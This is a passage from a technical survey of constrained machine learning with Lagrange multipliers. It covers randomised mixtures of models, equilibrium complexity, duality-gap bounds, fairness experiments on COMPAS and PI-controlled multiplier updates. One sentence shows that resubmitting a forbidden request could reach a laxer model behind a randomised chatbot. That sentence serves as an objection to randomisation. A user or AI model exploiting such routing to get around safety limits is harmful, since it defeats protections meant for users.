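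If the limit is meant to cap total harm across many users, this mixture does as well as a single model with a rate of 1%. It fails if every model in service has to meet the limit. If a developer draws one model at random and deploys only that one, there is a 60% chance in the cosine example that the deployed model always breaks the limit.

### Why m + 1 models are enough

After T rounds, the mixture contains T models, and storing and serving thousands of neural networks would be impractical. Cotter and colleagues prove that some equilibrium needs at most m + 1 models, where m is the number of constraints. The result requires the loss and constraint functions to be continuous and each player's set of choices to be compact, which is another reason to cap the multipliers.

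The proof starts from any mixed equilibrium and fixes the multipliers at their averages. Every model in the mixture must be a best reply to these averages, since the model player would otherwise drop it. The mixture affects which multipliers are best only through its m expected constraint values. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in m-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most m + 1 of them. So at most m + 1 of the models, suitably weighted, give the same expected constraint values. They also give the same expected loss, because all best replies have the same Lagrangian value.

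To find a small mixture in practice, Cotter and colleagues save T candidate models during training and measure the loss and every constraint function on each of them. They then choose the probabilities p₁, …, p_T with a linear program:

minimise Σ pₜ g₀(θₜ), subject to Σ pₜ gᵢ(θₜ) ≤ ε for every i, with pₜ ≥ 0 and Σ pₜ = 1.

If this linear program has a solution, it has an optimal one at a corner of its feasible region. With T unknowns, at least T of the conditions hold with equality at a corner. One of these is that the probabilities sum to one, and at most m come from the constraints. The remaining equalities, at least T − m − 1 of them, each set a probability to zero, so at most m + 1 models have nonzero probability. In the cosine example, with x = 0, 0.64 and π/2 as candidates and ε = 0, the program returns probabilities of 0.4, 0 and 0.6.

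If the equal-weight mixture of all the candidates satisfies the constraints to within ε, the program finds a mixture whose expected loss on the training data is no higher than that of the equal-weight mixture. This holds whether or not an oracle produced the candidates, so the method can also be applied to models from ordinary gradient training. In that case, Cotter and colleagues suggest using bisection to find the smallest ε that some mixture of the candidates can achieve. In an experiment on census data with four fairness constraints, the program reduced 100 linear models to three.

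### Four corrupted versions of MNIST

Cotter and colleagues also tested the program on a neural network. They used four versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten-digit images, with each version corrupted in a different way. The goal was to minimise the largest of the four losses. As a constrained problem, this means minimising a number ξ while keeping the loss on each version at or below ξ. The network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units. They trained it for 50,000 steps and saved a copy every 500 steps, which gave 100 candidates. For comparison, they trained the same network in the ordinary way on all four datasets together.

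| Test error (%) | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, mixture of 100 | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.01 | 2.52 |
| Ordinary training, last iterate | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 1.75 |
| Lagrangian, mixture of 100 | 2.04 | 2.15 | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| Lagrangian, linear program | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.62 |

The theorem allows a mixture of several models, but the linear program put all its weight on one network. That network had the lowest error on every set, and its worst error was 1.67%, compared with 1.92% for the last iterate of ordinary training. Some of this advantage may come from selection, since the linear program could choose the best of 100 networks, while the comparison used only the last network from ordinary training. The equal-weight Lagrangian mixture did worse than that last iterate, probably because it included networks from early in training.

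The experiment is a weak test of whether mixtures are needed. The chosen network misclassified at most 0.01% of the training images in any of the four sets, so the requirements hardly conflicted. In the cosine example, by contrast, any reduction in the objective moves the constrained quantity closer to its limit.

### Objections to deciding at random

Two applicants with identical records can get different decisions from a mixture, and so can one applicant who applies twice. People can also exploit the randomness by trying again. If a chatbot randomly sends one request in ten to a laxer model, a user who submits a forbidden request ten times has a 65% chance of reaching that model at least once.

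But requiring a classifier to be deterministic can increase its error under a fairness constraint. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which only two deterministic classifiers satisfy demographic parity, one that accepts everybody and one that rejects everybody. Both have an error rate of 1/2, while a randomised classifier can satisfy parity with an error rate of 3/8. It can accept a fraction of the people with identical features, rather than all or none of them, and so equalise acceptance rates that would otherwise differ between groups.

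Several methods turn a mixture into one deterministic classifier, and each can lose part of the guarantee. Cotter and colleagues suggest letting the models vote or averaging their scores, and describe both as heuristics. In the cosine example, the model at π/2 has 60% of the votes, so it would win every disagreement and voting would reproduce that infeasible model.

Retraining at the average multipliers, as Zhang and colleagues do, can fail too. In the cosine example, the average is λ = 1, and the new model is at one end of the interval or the other. It then either has an objective value of 1 instead of 0.8 or exceeds the limit by 0.4.

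*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) also studies hashing. A hash function turns each input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input, and this number replaces the random draw. A repeated application then gets the same answer, and across a varied population the acceptance rates stay close to those of the mixture. A peer review published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, reports that the resulting classifiers performed close to the original mixture and better than one based on a threshold. Hashing protects a chatbot less, because a user can get a new draw by changing one word of a prompt.

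Hashing also separates people who are nearly alike. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) shows that the earlier hashing method is close to the worst possible at treating similar people similarly, and analyses a simple alternative. Let f(x) be the mixture's probability of accepting applicant x. The developer draws one permanent threshold at random between 0 and 1 and accepts everyone whose f(x) is above it. Applicants with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52 then have only a 2% chance of getting different answers. However, the share of applicants accepted can differ greatly from the mixture's. If the mixture accepts everyone with probability 0.6, the threshold rule accepts either everyone or no one. The paper also develops a method that aims for a compromise between treating similar people similarly and preserving the mixture's overall acceptance rate.

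### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

A developer might look for a local equilibrium instead of a true one. At a local equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. When there is only one player, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum of a smooth non-convex loss in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) prove in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that when the payoff can be non-convex for the minimiser and non-concave for the maximiser, it is NP-hard even to decide whether an approximate global equilibrium exists. Local equilibria, where neither player can gain much by moving a distance of at most δ, always exist when δ is small enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. An algorithm that sees only function values and gradients can need a number of queries exponential in the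 number of variables to find a local equilibrium.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The standard example is a huge map of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one street leading in and at most one leading out, so the streets form separate lines and loops. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end, which must exist. A program can look up the neighbours of any junction, but the map may have 2ᴺ junctions, so following the line can take exponentially long. A problem belongs to PPAD if it can be efficiently translated into this one. It is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD can be efficiently translated into it, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

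The 2020 proof relied on coupled constraints, which make one player's permitted moves depend on the other's choice. Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (February 2026) that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player chooses freely from its own set. They trace the difficulty to the lack of a potential function, a quantity that improves with every step. In gradient descent, the loss is such a function because each sufficiently small step lowers it, so the method cannot cycle. Gradient descent-ascent has no potential function in general.

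Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, extended the hardness result to much simpler games, in which no term of the payoff multiplies more than two variables. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) independently reached a similar result.

In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (October 2026) proved that finding an approximate fixed point of gradient descent-ascent is CLS-hard even when each player controls only one number. CLS is the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS, where PLS is a class in which a potential function guarantees a solution. CLS-hardness is therefore a weaker result than PPAD-hardness. They also showed that any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries, so reducing the error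 a hundredfold takes about ten times as many. This rules out methods whose number of queries grows only with the number of correct digits. A program can still find rough answers by searching a grid, since there are only two variables.

### Why the Lagrangian game is easier

None of these hardness results covers the Lagrangian game. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, and therefore concave for the multiplier player, however complicated the network is. The players also choose from separate sets, because the choice of λ does not restrict the choice of θ. The hard games with separate sets all have payoffs that are non-concave for the maximiser. In the quadratic case, these payoffs can be linear in each variable separately, but they must include products of two of the maximiser's variables, and the Lagrangian contains no products of multipliers.

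Linearity in λ would not be enough for efficient computation if the players' sets were coupled. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, prove PPAD-hardness in the coupled case for payoffs that are quadratic for the minimiser and linear for the maximiser. Efficient algorithms exist for such payoffs when the sets are separate. Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022), in *STay-ON-the-Ridge*, summarise what is known about non-convex-concave games: a true equilibrium may not exist and the global problem is NP-hard, but local equilibria always exist and algorithms find them in polynomial time.

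Gradient descent-ascent is one such algorithm if the model moves much more slowly than the multipliers. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024) analyse this version in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*. They judge a model θ by the payoff after the maximiser's best reply, Φ(θ) = max over λ of L(θ, λ), and look for a stationary point, where small moves bring no first-order improvement in Φ. For smooth payoffs, the number of gradient evaluations needed to find such a point to within a tolerance ε is at most proportional to ε⁻⁶, or ε⁻⁸ when gradients are estimated from random batches. Halving ε multiplies these bounds by 64 and 256 respectively. The bounds improve to ε⁻² and ε⁻⁴ when the payoff is strongly concave in λ, but a payoff that is linear in λ does not meet this condition. More complicated algorithms with nested loops achieve ε⁻³ without strong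 concavity.

Lin and colleagues require a bounded set for the maximiser, so the multipliers need a cap. If the cap on their sum is R, the function Φ becomes

Φ(θ) = g₀(θ) + R · max(0, g₁(θ), …, gₘ(θ)).

A stationary point of this function can be infeasible. In the cosine example with R = 10, the slope of the Lagrangian in x is −sin x + λ cos x. When x is above about 1.47, this slope is negative for every λ the cap allows. A run that starts there moves to π/2 and stays there, with λ at its cap of 10 and the limit exceeded by 0.4. Raising the cap shrinks the region where this happens but never removes it, because the sine is flat at π/2 and even an enormous multiplier has no effect on the slope there.

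Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rate-improved Inexact Augmented Lagrangian Method for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization* that, in general, a stationary point of a game with bounded multipliers need not be feasible. The polynomial-time results therefore do not rule out a training run that converges as guaranteed but produces a model that violates its constraints.

The best feasible point, x ≈ 0.64, is also stationary, with λ = 0.75. But with λ fixed at that value, the point is a local maximum of the Lagrangian, and moving x by 0.1 in either direction lowers the Lagrangian by about 0.006. The point therefore counts as a local equilibrium only if δ is small compared with √ε. Plain gradient descent-ascent drifts away from it unless an extra term in the objective turns the maximum into a minimum.

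### When finding any feasible model is hard

Non-convex constraints can be hard to satisfy even without a loss to minimise, because they can encode logical puzzles. Let each variable x lie between 0 and 1, and impose x(1 − x) ≤ 0, which leaves only 0 and 1. The rule "a or not b or c" then becomes

x_a + (1 − x_b) + x_c ≥ 1.

Finding values that satisfy a long list of such rules is an NP-complete problem, so no polynomial-time method can always find a feasible point unless P = NP. Allowing small violations does not make the problem easier. If each x(1 − x) is at most 0.09, every variable is within 0.1 of 0 or 1. If each rule's sum is also at least 0.9, rounding the variables solves the puzzle, because three terms that round to 0 would add up to at most 0.3.

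Convergence theorems for non-convex constraints rule out such cases by assumption. Li and colleagues use a regularity condition under which some small move always reduces the violation of a violated constraint. Roughly, the gradient of the squared violation must be at least proportional to the violation, after allowing for the edges of the parameter set. Under this condition, their method finds a nearly feasible, nearly stationary point in about ε⁻³ gradient steps. The cosine example breaks the condition at π/2, where the violation is 0.4 and its gradient is zero. *Complexity of Linearized Perturbed Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2025) describes the same risk for penalty methods and for augmented Lagrangian methods, which add a quadratic term in the violation. Without a regularity condition, both can converge to an infeasible point where no small move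 reduces the violation.

Linear constraints are an exception. *Stochastic Smoothed Primal-Dual Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2025) recounts that Zhang and Luo obtained a rate of ε⁻² for such constraints without any such condition, even with a non-convex loss. Their result covers limits on weighted sums of a network's parameters, but not limits on its error rates or harmful outputs, which are not linear in those parameters.

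Another option is to start from a feasible model. The method in *Inexact Proximal-Point Penalty Methods for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization* (2019) then needs no regularity condition, although the bound on its running time rises from about ε⁻³ to ε⁻⁴. A feasible model is sometimes easy to find, since a chatbot that refuses every request, for example, should satisfy most limits on harmful answers. But such a model is useless for its task, and the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which may be far from the best feasible model.

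## When a large model class makes the duality gap small

The gap in the cosine example arises because the model is very rigid. It is a single number x, the same for every input. A neural network can give different outputs for different inputs, and a large one can approximate almost any function. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses this flexibility to argue that the duality gap is small for rich model classes. The paper shows that the gap is zero when the model player may choose any function, then bounds the error from using networks instead.

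### Convex in functions, non-convex in weights

A problem can be non-convex in a model's weights but convex in the function the model computes. One example is the model f(x) = w₁w₂x with squared loss, where the correct output is always x. The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give f(x) = x and zero loss. Averaging the two outputs gives x again, but averaging the weights gives (1.25, 1.25), so f(x) ≈ 1.56x and the loss is positive.

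Squared loss and cross-entropy are both convex in the model's output. If the constraint functions are too, the following functional problem is convex:

minimise g₀(φ) over φ in F, subject to gᵢ(φ) ≤ 0 for every i.

Here F contains every network in the class, every average of their outputs, and the limits of such averages. Slater's condition then makes the duality gap zero, as in any convex problem.

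### Zero gap without convex losses

Many fairness and safety requirements count decisions, and a count is not convex in the model's output. Chamon and colleagues prove that the gap is still zero for classification problems if:

- some function in F satisfies every constraint strictly;
- no single input has a positive probability, given its label;
- F contains every splice of two of its functions, meaning a function that copies one of them on some region of inputs and the other everywhere else.

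The proof uses splices in place of mixtures. For any two functions and any share p, Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees a region of inputs that accounts for exactly the share p of both functions' expected loss and of all their expected constraint values. A splice that copies the first function on this region and the second elsewhere has exactly the weighted average of their losses and constraint values. The set of loss and constraint values that functions can achieve, together with all worse values, is therefore convex. A plane can touch this set at the constrained optimum without cutting through it, and the plane's slopes are the multipliers that close the duality gap. The strictly feasible function ensures that the plane is not vertical, so the multipliers are finite.

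To see this effect in the cosine problem, let the input u be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the model choose an output φ(u) between 0 and π/2 for each input. The goal is now to minimise the expected cosine while keeping the expected sine at or below 0.6. A model that outputs 0 when u is below 0.4 and π/2 otherwise meets the limit exactly. Its expected cosine is 0.4, which equals the dual optimum. The model is deterministic, so it achieves this without the random draw that was needed before, much as hashing does. The drawback is that the limit applies only to the average, and the model exceeds it on the same 60% of inputs every time.

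The condition on inputs excludes data in which many people have identical records, such as a table with a few yes-or-no columns, because a deterministic model cannot split identical records in the required proportion. Any finite training set also violates the condition, so Chamon and colleagues prove the result for the whole population and bound the sampling error separately.

A model that can divide the inputs only coarsely has an intermediate duality gap. Suppose the model must give a single output for each of K equal blocks of inputs. The dual optimum is 0.4 for every K, because the Lagrangian can be minimized separately on each block.

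| Blocks K | Best feasible objective | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.479 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.404 | 0.004 |

The gap is always small when K is large, but it does not shrink steadily as K grows, because five blocks happen to divide exactly into 40% and 60%.

### The loss from using a network

For networks, Chamon and colleagues prove the bound

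duality gap ≤ M · ν · (1 + ‖λ̃‖₁).

Changing the model's output by δ changes the loss and each constraint function by at most Mδ. For every function in F, some network's output differs from it by at most ν on average. The term ‖λ̃‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for the functional problem after tightening every limit by Mν.

The proof starts from the best function for this tightened problem. Some network is within ν of that function, so its constraint values are at most Mν higher and it still satisfies the original limits. Its loss is also at most Mν higher, which accounts for the 1 in the bound. Tightening the limits raises the optimal loss by at most Mν times the sum of the multipliers, which accounts for the other term.

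With M = 1, ν = 0.01 and multipliers that sum to 4, the gap is at most 0.05. If they sum to 99, the bound is 1, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Chamon and colleagues use a margin to bound this sum, as Uzawa did. If the loss ranges from 0 to B and some network satisfies the tightened constraints with a further margin ξ, the multipliers sum to at most B/ξ.

Strict safety limits keep the margin ξ small. Suppose a smooth, nonnegative harm score may average at most 0.01. Then Mν + ξ cannot exceed 0.01. Even with Mν = 0.001, ξ is at most 0.009, so the multipliers may sum to 111 and the bound on the gap is about 0.11. The true multipliers may be far smaller. When Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier with a limit on its loss under adversarial perturbations, the multiplier rose above 200 early on but ended between 0 and 0.5. If the final value was close to optimal, the bound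 is at most about 1.5Mν.

This bound for networks requires a smooth harm score because a yes-or-no count jumps at the decision threshold and so has no finite M. The zero-gap theorem for functions does cover counts. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) extends the argument to constraints that must hold at individual inputs, and again finds that richer model classes have smaller gaps.

### Why a small gap does not make the model feasible

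The bound compares two optimal values. It does not guarantee that the trained model satisfies the constraints, because many models can minimise the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, and some of them may violate the constraints.

In the cosine problem with five blocks, the gap is zero and the optimal multiplier is 1. At that value each block can output either 0 or π/2 without changing the Lagrangian, so there are 32 minimisers. Ten of them use π/2 in exactly three blocks and solve the constrained problem. Six use it in four or five blocks and violate the constraint. The other 16 are feasible but have a higher objective than necessary. Training with a best-response oracle still jumps between two bad models as λ passes 1, even though the gap is zero.

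*The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2020) stated that the model that solves the dual problem is feasible. Their 2021 paper claims only that at least one minimiser at the optimal multipliers is feasible. The weaker claim is true with one constraint, because some weighted average of these minimisers satisfies the constraint, so they cannot all violate it.

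With two constraints, the weaker claim can fail too. Suppose models A and B both have zero loss. A violates the first constraint by 0.1 and satisfies the second with 0.1 to spare, and B does the reverse. A third model, C, satisfies both constraints comfortably but has a loss of 1. The Lagrangian values of A and B sum to zero whatever the multipliers are, so the dual function never exceeds zero. Multipliers of zero are therefore optimal, and the only models that minimise the Lagrangian there are A and B, both infeasible. The 2021 proof fails in such cases because it sets negative constraint values to zero before averaging, so one model's slack cannot offset another's violation.

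That paper's guarantees for its training algorithm are weaker. For the final model and multipliers, Chamon and colleagues bound only the error in the Lagrangian's value, and they acknowledge that the model may be neither feasible nor close to optimal. Their guarantee on the constraints holds only if the model is drawn at random from all those produced in training.

### Bounding the violation

*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) gives conditions under which every minimiser at the optimal multipliers is nearly feasible. The most important new condition is that the loss is strongly convex in the function, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. For any multipliers, the functional problem then has a single minimiser, which changes gradually with the multipliers, so the jumps in the cosine example can't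 occur.

They also assume that:

- the constraint functions are convex, and neither they nor the loss change abruptly;
- some function satisfies all the constraints strictly, and with lower constraint values than any of the minimisers;
- at the optimum, no constraint's gradient is a combination of the others';
- every function in F has a network within ν of it.

Let φ\* be the best feasible function and θ̂ any network that minimises the Lagrangian at the network problem's optimal multipliers λ\*. Elenter and colleagues prove that

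‖g(θ̂) − g(φ\*)‖² ≤ 2βMν(1 + ‖λ\*‖₁)(1 + √(β/μ))²,

where g collects the values of all the constraint functions. Since φ\* satisfies every constraint, the square root of the right-hand side also limits how far θ̂ can violate any of them.

The numbers β and μ are the greatest and smallest curvature of the functional problem's dual function between its own optimal multipliers and λ\*. The slope of the dual function equals the constraint values, so a large β means a small change in the multipliers can change those values a lot. A small μ means the dual function is nearly flat near its maximum, so a small approximation error can move the optimal multipliers a long way. In the x² example, the dual function λ − λ²/4 has curvature ½ everywhere. In the cosine example, the dual function has a kink at λ = 1, where its slope jumps from 0.4 to −0.6, so there is no finite β and the bound does not apply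 there.

The proof bounds the same two effects. Replacing the best function for λ\* with the best network changes the constraint values by at most √(2βMν(1 + ‖λ\*‖₁)). Moving from λ\* to the functional problem's optimal multipliers changes them further, by at most √(β/μ) times that bound.

With M = β = μ = 1 and multipliers that sum to 4, the two bounds are:

| Approximation error ν | Bound on duality gap | Bound on violation |
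|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.063 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.0063 |

The gap shrinks in proportion to ν, but the violation shrinks only in proportion to the square root of ν. Guaranteeing a violation below 0.01 requires a ν of 0.0000025. If μ is 0.01 instead of 1, every bound in the last column is 5.5 times as large.

Squared loss is strongly convex, but cross-entropy nearly loses this property when a yes-or-no classifier outputs an unbounded score and makes confident predictions. The loss's curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Treating the probability as the output restores strong convexity but makes M large. If the model may give the correct answer a probability of 1%, M is at least 100.

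The theorem also does not cover constraints on counts, because they are not convex. It covers the four-fifths rule if the rule compares average scores, which are linear in the model's output, but not if the rule compares the shares of applicants accepted.

### The fairness experiments

Elenter and colleagues tested the theory on COMPAS, a ProPublica dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The constraints required predictions to stay almost the same when only a person's recorded gender or race changed. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, could be at most 0.001. Changing a predicted probability from 50% to about 52% produces a divergence of that size. The model was a two-layer network with 64 hidden units, trained for 400 iterations.

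In one run, after training accuracy had settled about halfway through, all but one of the constraints were each violated on 30–45% of iterations. At least one constraint was violated on 85% of the iterations shown, so a developer who stopped at a random point in that stretch would have had only a 15% chance of getting a model that met every constraint.

The theorem allows this result because it limits the size of violations, not how often they occur. The theorem also applies to exact minimisers at the optimal multipliers, whereas the multipliers keep changing during training. In one comparison, the last iterate and a random mixture of the iterates had similar accuracy and constraint violations. Both were fairer and slightly less accurate than an unconstrained network.

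Elenter and colleagues varied the richness of the model class by projecting the data onto fewer dimensions before giving it to the network. The largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as the number of dimensions grew. This agrees with the theory, but the projection also removes information from the inputs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of network size.

Chamon and colleagues had also used COMPAS, limiting the predicted reoffending rate for each racial group to at most one percentage point above the overall rate. On test data, a logistic classifier without the constraint predicted reoffending for 52.2% of African-Americans and 38.4% of everyone. With the constraint, the rate for African-Americans was 1.5 points above the average across races, which was much closer to parity but still slightly over the limit. Overall accuracy barely changed.

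### Equality constraints

Parity between groups is an equality constraint, g(θ) = 0. It can be written as two inequalities, g(θ) ≤ 0 and −g(θ) ≤ 0, but no model satisfies both strictly, so the theorems above do not apply. Barthakur and Chamon extend the theory to equalities in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025). Instead of a strictly feasible model, they require that for every small change to the constraints' targets, some model meets the new targets. Multipliers for equalities can be negative, so the training loop does not clip them at zero.

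Their bound on the gap has an extra term:

duality gap ≤ Mν(1 + ‖λ‖₁) + M · M_θ · R(ν).

For inequalities, the proof tightened the limits so that a nearby network would still satisfy the original ones. An equality cannot be tightened, so the nearest network may miss the target by up to Mν, and the proof has to move that network's parameters until it meets the target exactly. R(ν) is the greatest distance the parameters may have to move, and M_θ limits how fast the outputs change as they move.

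The extra term can be much larger than the original one. Suppose the constraint is θ³ = 0 and the permitted violation is 0.001. Then θ can be as large as 0.1, so R is 0.1. With M = 1, M_θ = 10, ν = 0.001 and multipliers that sum to 4, the original term is 0.005 and the extra term is 1.

The theorem about training guarantees that the Lagrangian's average over all rounds is within 2ρ of the dual optimum if the oracle is accurate to within ρ, the dual step is small enough and there are enough rounds. Barthakur and Chamon note that this does not establish whether any particular model is feasible or close to optimal. In the cosine example, the Lagrangian is close to 0.4 whenever λ is close to 1, yet the model from every round either violates the constraint or has the worst possible objective value.

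Their experiments replaced the oracle with a single gradient step and smoothed the decision counts. On ten random splits of COMPAS, equality constraints gave the smallest differences between groups' rates. A tolerance of 0.0001 gave similar results, while 0.01 left noticeably larger differences.

Another experiment required zero training loss on each class of CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories. Test accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary training. The correlation between the classes' final multipliers and their test errors was 0.89, so the multipliers indicated which classes were difficult even though the network had fitted all the training images.

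### Assumptions that are hard to check

Oracle errors can outweigh the benefit of a large network. In the convergence result of Elenter and colleagues, the oracle error ρ and a term that shrinks with the dual step size both add to Mν(1 + ‖λ‖₁). In the example with ν = 0.0001, the bound on violations was 0.063. An oracle error of ρ = 0.01 raises it to 0.29, even with a negligible step size.

The result also concerns the round with the highest dual value, which a developer cannot identify without knowing the true minimum of the Lagrangian in each round. It bounds the constraint violation of a model that exactly minimises the Lagrangian for that round's multipliers, but the oracle may have returned a different model.

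Elenter and colleagues justify the oracle by citing evidence that large networks can be trained well despite non-convexity. That evidence is strongest for fitting data without constraints. A training loss cannot be negative, so a network with a loss near zero is known to be near the global minimum. The Lagrangian has no such known lower bound when the requirements conflict with the task, because its minimum depends on how much they conflict.

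The approximation error ν is no easier to determine. Universal approximation theorems guarantee that enough hidden units make ν as small as desired, but they do not give its value for a particular network and dataset. A larger network also needs more training examples to ensure that constraints met in training hold on new data.

A developer also can't avoid relying on ν by measuring the duality gap directly. A dual value is a valid lower bound only if it comes from the true minimum of the Lagrangian, and training may end at a higher value.

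Some of the remaining error may not depend on the training method. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) describes this error with a constant, the closure-realization gap, which measures how far the solutions recovered from the dual problem are from being feasible. The constant is zero when the dual problem is well behaved. Otherwise it is a property of the learning problem, so a better optimiser cannot remove it.

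## Oscillating multipliers and the methods that damp them

In the COMPAS run described above, the network violated at least one constraint on 85% of the iterations shown, even though its accuracy had settled. A richer model class would not necessarily have helped, because gradient descent-ascent can fail to converge even in a game with a saddle point and no duality gap.

### A game that never settles

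Let one player choose x to minimise the product xy, and let the other choose y to maximise it. This is the Lagrangian of a problem with no loss and the single constraint x = 0. The multiplier is y, which can be negative because the constraint is an equality. The only saddle point is x = y = 0. If both players step at once, each using the other's old value, the updates are

x ← x − ηy,  y ← y + ηx.

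The step (−ηy, ηx) is always at right angles to the line from the saddle point to (x, y), so by Pythagoras' theorem each step multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. A smaller η slows the outward spiral but never reverses it.

If the players alternate, so that the second uses the first one's new value, x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. The pair (x, y) therefore moves around an ellipse, and the last iterate does not converge to the saddle point. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the pair's distance from the saddle point stays between 0.976 and 1.026, and each circuit takes about 63 steps.

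Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that averaging helps only when the players alternate. After 1,000 steps, the average pair is within 0.03 of the saddle point if the players alternate, but about 1.4 away, farther than the starting point, if they move simultaneously. The earlier regret bounds do not apply to the simultaneous case because they assume that the players choose from bounded sets.

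Gidel and colleagues also analyse extrapolation, in which both players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, and apply those gradients from the original point. In the xy game with η = 0.1, this reduces the distance to the saddle point to 0.7% of its starting value in 1,000 steps. Each step needs two gradient calculations, but a variant needs only one because it reuses an old gradient. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models.

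### Overshoot in training

A loss that curves upwards damps the circling, but x can still overshoot far when the dual step is much larger than the primal step. In the earlier run on x² subject to x ≥ 1, the dual step was only twice the primal step, and x peaked at about 1.01. With a dual step of 1 and a primal step of 0.01, x peaks at 1.73. The multiplier rises while x is below 1, so when x passes 1, at step 17, the multiplier is 10.4, although its correct value is 2. The excess pushes x to its peak at step 31, where the loss is 3 instead of 1. After 300 steps, x is still swinging around 1 by more than 1%.

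Ratios of this size are common in practice. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) lists the default settings of three codebases for safe reinforcement learning, in which the multiplier's nominal step size is 117 to 167 times the policy's. Convergence proofs in that field usually assume that the multiplier moves more slowly than the policy. Developers have a reason to choose a fast multiplier, because a slow one leaves a constraint violated for a long time.

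### Responding to the change in violation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that gradient ascent on a multiplier is what engineers call integral control. The multiplier depends on the accumulated violation, so it lags behind the current one. Their remedy adds a term for the latest change:

λ ← max(0, λ + η g(θₜ) + ω (g(θₜ) − g(θₜ₋₁))).

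When the violation is shrinking, the new term is negative and slows the multiplier's rise before the model reaches the limit. Over many rounds, these terms add up to ω times the current violation, apart from a constant and the effects of clipping. This is why the rule is called proportional-integral (PI) control. Optimisation researchers call it optimistic ascent.

In the x² run above, setting ω = 18 limits the multiplier's peak to 4.3, and x never exceeds 1 and comes within 1% of it after about 70 steps.

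Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Plain ascent produced oscillations or overshoot in most of the environments. The proportional term damped most of the oscillations while keeping rewards relatively high. A much larger dual step also steadied the hazard costs, but it lowered rewards because the multiplier swung between extremes. Adding a derivative term, proportional to any recent increase in cost, makes the rule a PID controller. In one of the harder environments, this term removed the overshoot that remained under PI control.

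Ordinary momentum is easy to add because most optimisers already offer it, but it makes overshoot worse. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) prove in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that it is equivalent to a smoothed PI rule with a negative proportional coefficient, so it raises the multiplier more strongly when the violation is shrinking. Negative momentum has a positive coefficient, and *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) shows that a suitable amount of it makes alternating updates converge in games like xy.

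Sohrabi and colleagues compared these rules on a linear classifier that had to separate two kinds of iris by a set margin. Only PI control found the optimal multipliers, although every run that did not diverge classified all the flowers correctly.

They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with each constrained layer limited to at most 30% of its connections. A layer that keeps far fewer than the limit allows loses capacity for no benefit. "Restarts" in the table means resetting a multiplier to zero as soon as the model satisfies the corresponding constraint.

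| Multiplier update | Test accuracy (%) | Lowest layer, points from limit | Highest layer, points from limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 84.1 | −27.8 | −5.2 |
| Positive momentum (0.3) | 82.5 | −26.3 | −2.3 |
| Gradient ascent with restarts | 85.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| PI control | 86.2 | −1.7 | 0.1 |

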